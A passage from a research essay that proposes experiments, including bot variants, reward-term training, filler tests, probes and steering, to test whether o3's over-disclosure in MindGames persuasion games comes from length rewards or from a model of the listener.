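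Models may treat a limit as a target, so the phrase "up to 900 characters" could produce long messages even from a model that doesn't otherwise tend to write at length. Researchers could check for this by also running games in which the instructions mention no limit.

### Filler in place of facts

Replacing the facts in a message with filler would show what the people or models judging it respond to. Hu and colleagues padded GPT-4's answers with irrelevant detail, and Zhao and colleagues replaced a persuader's reasoning with meaningless text of equal length, but nobody appears to have run this test on messages from MindGames.

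Researchers could make three equally long versions of each of o3's messages: the original, one with filler in place of the facts the listener didn't need, and one with filler in place of the facts the listener did need. Reward models would then score all three versions, and each human listener would read one version and choose a proposal.

If a reward model responds to length, all three versions should score about the same. If it responds to information, both versions with filler should score lower, and it shouldn't matter which facts are missing. If it takes into account what the listener doesn't know, only the version without the needed facts should score lower, but this requires showing the reward model what the listener knew. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for learning about its listener.

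Odd filler can put readers off, so the filler should be true and on topic, such as a sentence about when the committee meets. Researchers should also first measure whether each reward model scores longer answers higher or lower, since *One Bias After Another* found both patterns.

### Listeners who volunteer and listeners who refuse

o3 may have done badly in Hidden because its listener volunteered nothing. Human listeners volunteer more, but they also differ from the bot in many other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of volunteering.

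A proposed set of bots would differ only in this respect:

- A volunteering bot states its values and the five facts it knows before the persuader's first message.
- A chatty bot opens with an equally long message about something irrelevant.
- The present bot answers when asked.
- An evasive bot declines to answer questions about itself.

The volunteering bot has to speak first because the persuader can't take back a harmful fact once it has shared it. In the published Hidden game, o3 put facts about all three proposals into its opening message, so a bot that introduced itself afterwards would have been too late.

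If o3's trouble comes from habits suited to cooperative partners, its win rate against the volunteering bot should approach the 65% it reached in Revealed. The length-reward explanation is compatible with this, but it predicts that o3 will still state many more facts than it needs. The listener-model explanation makes its most distinctive prediction about the evasive bot. A persuader that asks questions to learn should give up after a refusal or two and start to tell selectively, for example by not mentioning the third proposal, while one that asks out of conversational routine should ask as many questions as before.

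A win against the bot that volunteers information would show only that o3 can use what it is told in conversation, not that it can seek information out.

### Copies of one model with different rewards

The most direct test of the length-reward explanation is to vary the reward. Researchers would take several copies of one open model and train each with

reward = R + a × (words / 100) + b × (number of facts),

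where R is an ordinary reward model's score. The copies would differ only in a and b, each of which could be negative, zero or positive. The training should use ordinary requests for advice and explanations, without persuasion or MindGames. It would be no surprise if a bonus for facts made a model state more facts in the answers that earned it. The conjecture requires the habit to carry over to a game in which extra facts lose, so the test is to count disclosures and questions when the trained copies play Hidden.

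If the number of disclosures rises and falls with a, a reward for length is enough to produce the behaviour. If it changes only with b, a reward for information is needed. If both terms change ordinary answers but neither changes what the copies do in Hidden, that would be evidence against the length-reward explanation, at least for that model. The listener-model explanation predicts that D stays the same whatever the values of a and b.

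Lamparth and colleagues came closest to this design with their length penalties, but they did not include a length bonus or a term for facts, or test persuasion. Their model lost accuracy, so a copy that tells less and loses more in this experiment may also have lost some of its general ability. Its results in Revealed would help show whether it has.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different models and tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length. The number of training runs matters more than the number of games, because a thousand games played by one trained copy are evidence about only one run.

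The starting model has to be able to play the game. GPT-4o and the Llama models seldom won even in Revealed, so a change in how they choose facts would be hard to see. DeepSeek-R1 would be a better choice but is far more expensive to train.

Two more groups of copies would help explain why the model asks so few questions. One group would be rewarded after several simulated turns, as in Wu and colleagues' training, instead of after a single reply. If those copies ask questions earlier in Hidden even though their length term is unchanged, scoring single replies is part of the cause.

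The other group would be rewarded for persuasion itself, as in the training by Cheng and You, but with the rational bot as the listener. Telling everything would never earn a reward, so this training would show whether a model can learn to ask when asking helps it earn one. The model might learn the salesman's rule instead, but games against Bots 1 and 2 would reveal this, because the rule gives a D of zero.

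An easier experiment is to compare the versions of an open model that its developers saved before and after preference training. Hu and colleagues did this for the length of Tülu 2's answers, but not for the facts and questions it produces when persuading. If the length-reward explanation is right, disclosures should jump between the two versions. If the earlier version already disclosed as much, it probably picked up the behaviour by imitating text, and reward would not be needed to explain it. The results would be harder to interpret than those from training copies, because each stage changes many things at once and the earlier version may not understand the rules of the game.

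These results would show whether a certain kind of reward can produce o3's behaviour, but they could not prove what happened to o3.

### Finding a belief inside a model is not enough

Behaviour alone may not show whether a persuader uses a picture of its listener, so researchers can also look at its internal activity. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from this activity.

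Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on a small model, Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. They used the probes to predict whether a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" was true according to Noor, and separately whether it was actually true. For Noor's belief, probes on most of the model's attention heads (the parts that carry information from one word to another) did no better than chance, but probes on some heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

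A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The two versions of the story contain different words, so the model's activity will differ between them whether or not it uses the information, and a probe can learn to detect that difference.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction a probe had found. They pushed the model's activity in that direction and then asked it about the character's belief.

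| Direction of the push | Correct when the belief is true | Correct when the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Random | 97% | 33% |
| Character believes the statement | 96% | 30% |
| Character believes it, but it is really false | 85% | 66% |

The direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, although the probe decoded that belief well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about what is really true may have outweighed it. The direction that combined the two perspectives doubled the accuracy on false beliefs, so the model's answers do depend on something along it. It also raised the accuracy of predicting what a character with a false belief would do next from 30% to 40%.

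Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and worked out what the information does. They wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. While Llama-3-70B answered a question about one story, they replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from another. In one pair of stories, the correct answers were coffee and tea. Copying the activity from a late layer changed the model's answer from coffee to tea, as expected if the copy contained the answer. Copying it from certain earlier layers changed the answer to beer, which was correct in neither story.

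Beer was the first drink mentioned in the story that received the copy, and tea was the first in the story the copy came from. The earlier layers therefore held a pointer to the first drink, which the model used to look up the answer. Prakash and colleagues found a similar lookup when the story specified that one character could see the other. This lookup lets the model add what the observer saw to the observer's beliefs.

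These experiments show that models can use internal records of who believes what to answer questions about stories, but not that they use such records when deciding what to say to somebody. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's correct predictions about others do not always carry over to its own behaviour, and that its internal representations of others' beliefs are sensitive to wording changes that shouldn't matter, so a direction found using stories about milk may be useless in a negotiation about AI policy.

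### Changing what a persuader takes its listener to know

Bots 1 and 2 would allow a direct test, which is a proposal. Researchers would have an open model play Revealed games against both, record its internal activity h just before it writes, and calculate

d = average h with Bot 1 − average h with Bot 2.

The games differ only in which benefit of A the bot doesn't know about, so d should contain little else. The researchers then add d to the model's activity in a new game against Bot 2. If the model chooses facts based on what it thinks the listener doesn't know, it should now treat Bot 2 like Bot 1. It would tell Bot 2 that A raises safety, which Bot 2 already knows, leave out A's effect on speed, and lose the game. If the length-reward explanation is right, adding d should not change what the model says.

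The main danger is that d alters more than the model's picture of the listener. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines which attention heads respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same heads responded to a photograph taken before an object moved, and to a copied variable that kept its old value in a computer program. Pushing these heads in a direction taken from the photograph stories had 111% of the effect on answers about beliefs that a direction from the belief stories had. A direction from the programs had 75% of that effect.

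The apparent representation of the listener's belief may thus be a general marker for an out-of-date record. Adding d might also disrupt the model's ability to track what the proposals do or what it has already written, which would change its disclosures for reasons unrelated to the listener's belief. The researchers should ask the altered model what each proposal does, and try the same change on a task that involves an incomplete list but no listener.

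This finding doesn't count against the listener-model explanation, because a persuader could well track what its listener knows with the same machinery it uses for old photographs, as long as the result guides what it says. Sahin and colleagues studied short stories with a single change, and they leave open whether the models also have machinery specific to beliefs.

### Turning length down

The matching experiment for length would alter the activity that controls how much the model writes. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) changed the length of a model's output by scaling particular hidden units in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, and the text stayed as informative. They conclude that models represent length partly separately from meaning. *One Bias After Another* removed a length direction p from reward models by replacing the activity h with h − (p·h)p, which deletes the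 part of h that lies along p. Nobody appears to have tried either method on a persuader.

If o3-like telling comes from a habit of writing at length, turning length down should also reduce the number of disclosures. Moon and colleagues' result suggests that the messages might instead get shorter but keep their facts. That would fit either a habit of supplying information or a deliberate choice of facts, which D could distinguish.

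Such interventions are often unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested directions derived from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between cases and was often the opposite. Researchers should therefore report how many individual games moved in the expected direction, and compare the results with those from a random vector of the same size.

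The two interventions would be most informative if run on the same model. If d changes only which facts the persuader states, and the length direction changes only how many, then the model represents its listener and also has a separate tendency to tell a lot. This would be internal evidence for the mixed explanation, which a penalty on stating facts tests through behavior.

### The designs and their predictions

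| Design | Status | Length-reward predicts | Listener-model predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bots that differ in one known fact | Proposal | Same facts to both; D near 0 | D near 1 in Revealed, and in Hidden after asking | Repeating known facts is free, so D may be low anyway |
| Price on each fact | Proposal; Ackerman ran a related game | Useless facts persist; questions don't increase | Useless facts vanish first; questions increase | Obeying the price as an instruction, or ignoring points |
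| Bot that wants to hear a drawback first | Proposal | Same messages as before | Admits a harmless drawback at once | Trained openness |
| Separate limits on words and facts | Proposal; Hackenburg and colleagues limited words and speed together | Fills whichever limit training rewarded | Neither limit matters much once it has asked | Treating a limit as a target |
| Filler of equal length | Run on other texts by Hu and by Zhao and their colleagues; proposal for MindGames | Judges reward length or facts, whoever the listener is | Judges reward only the facts that this listener needed | Odd filler; reward models that dislike length |
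| Volunteering and evasive bots | Proposal | Telling stays high with every bot | Fewer, better-chosen facts; stops asking the evasive bot | Using offered information isn't the same as seeking it |
| Copies trained with different length and fact terms | Partly run by Lamparth and colleagues, without persuasion | Disclosures in Hidden follow the terms | D stays the same | Lost ability; too few training runs |
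| Versions before and after preference training | Run for length by Hu and colleagues; proposal for facts and questions | Disclosures jump after preference training | No jump in useless facts | Each stage changes many things |
| Altering what the model takes the listener to know | Run on stories by Zhu and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues; proposal for persuasion | Disclosures don't change | The persuader states the fact that the other bot lacked | The change disturbs general record-keeping |
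| Turning length down inside the model | Run on general text by Moon and colleagues; proposal for persuasion | Disclosures fall, needed or not | Needed facts remain | Steering that works on average but fails in many games |
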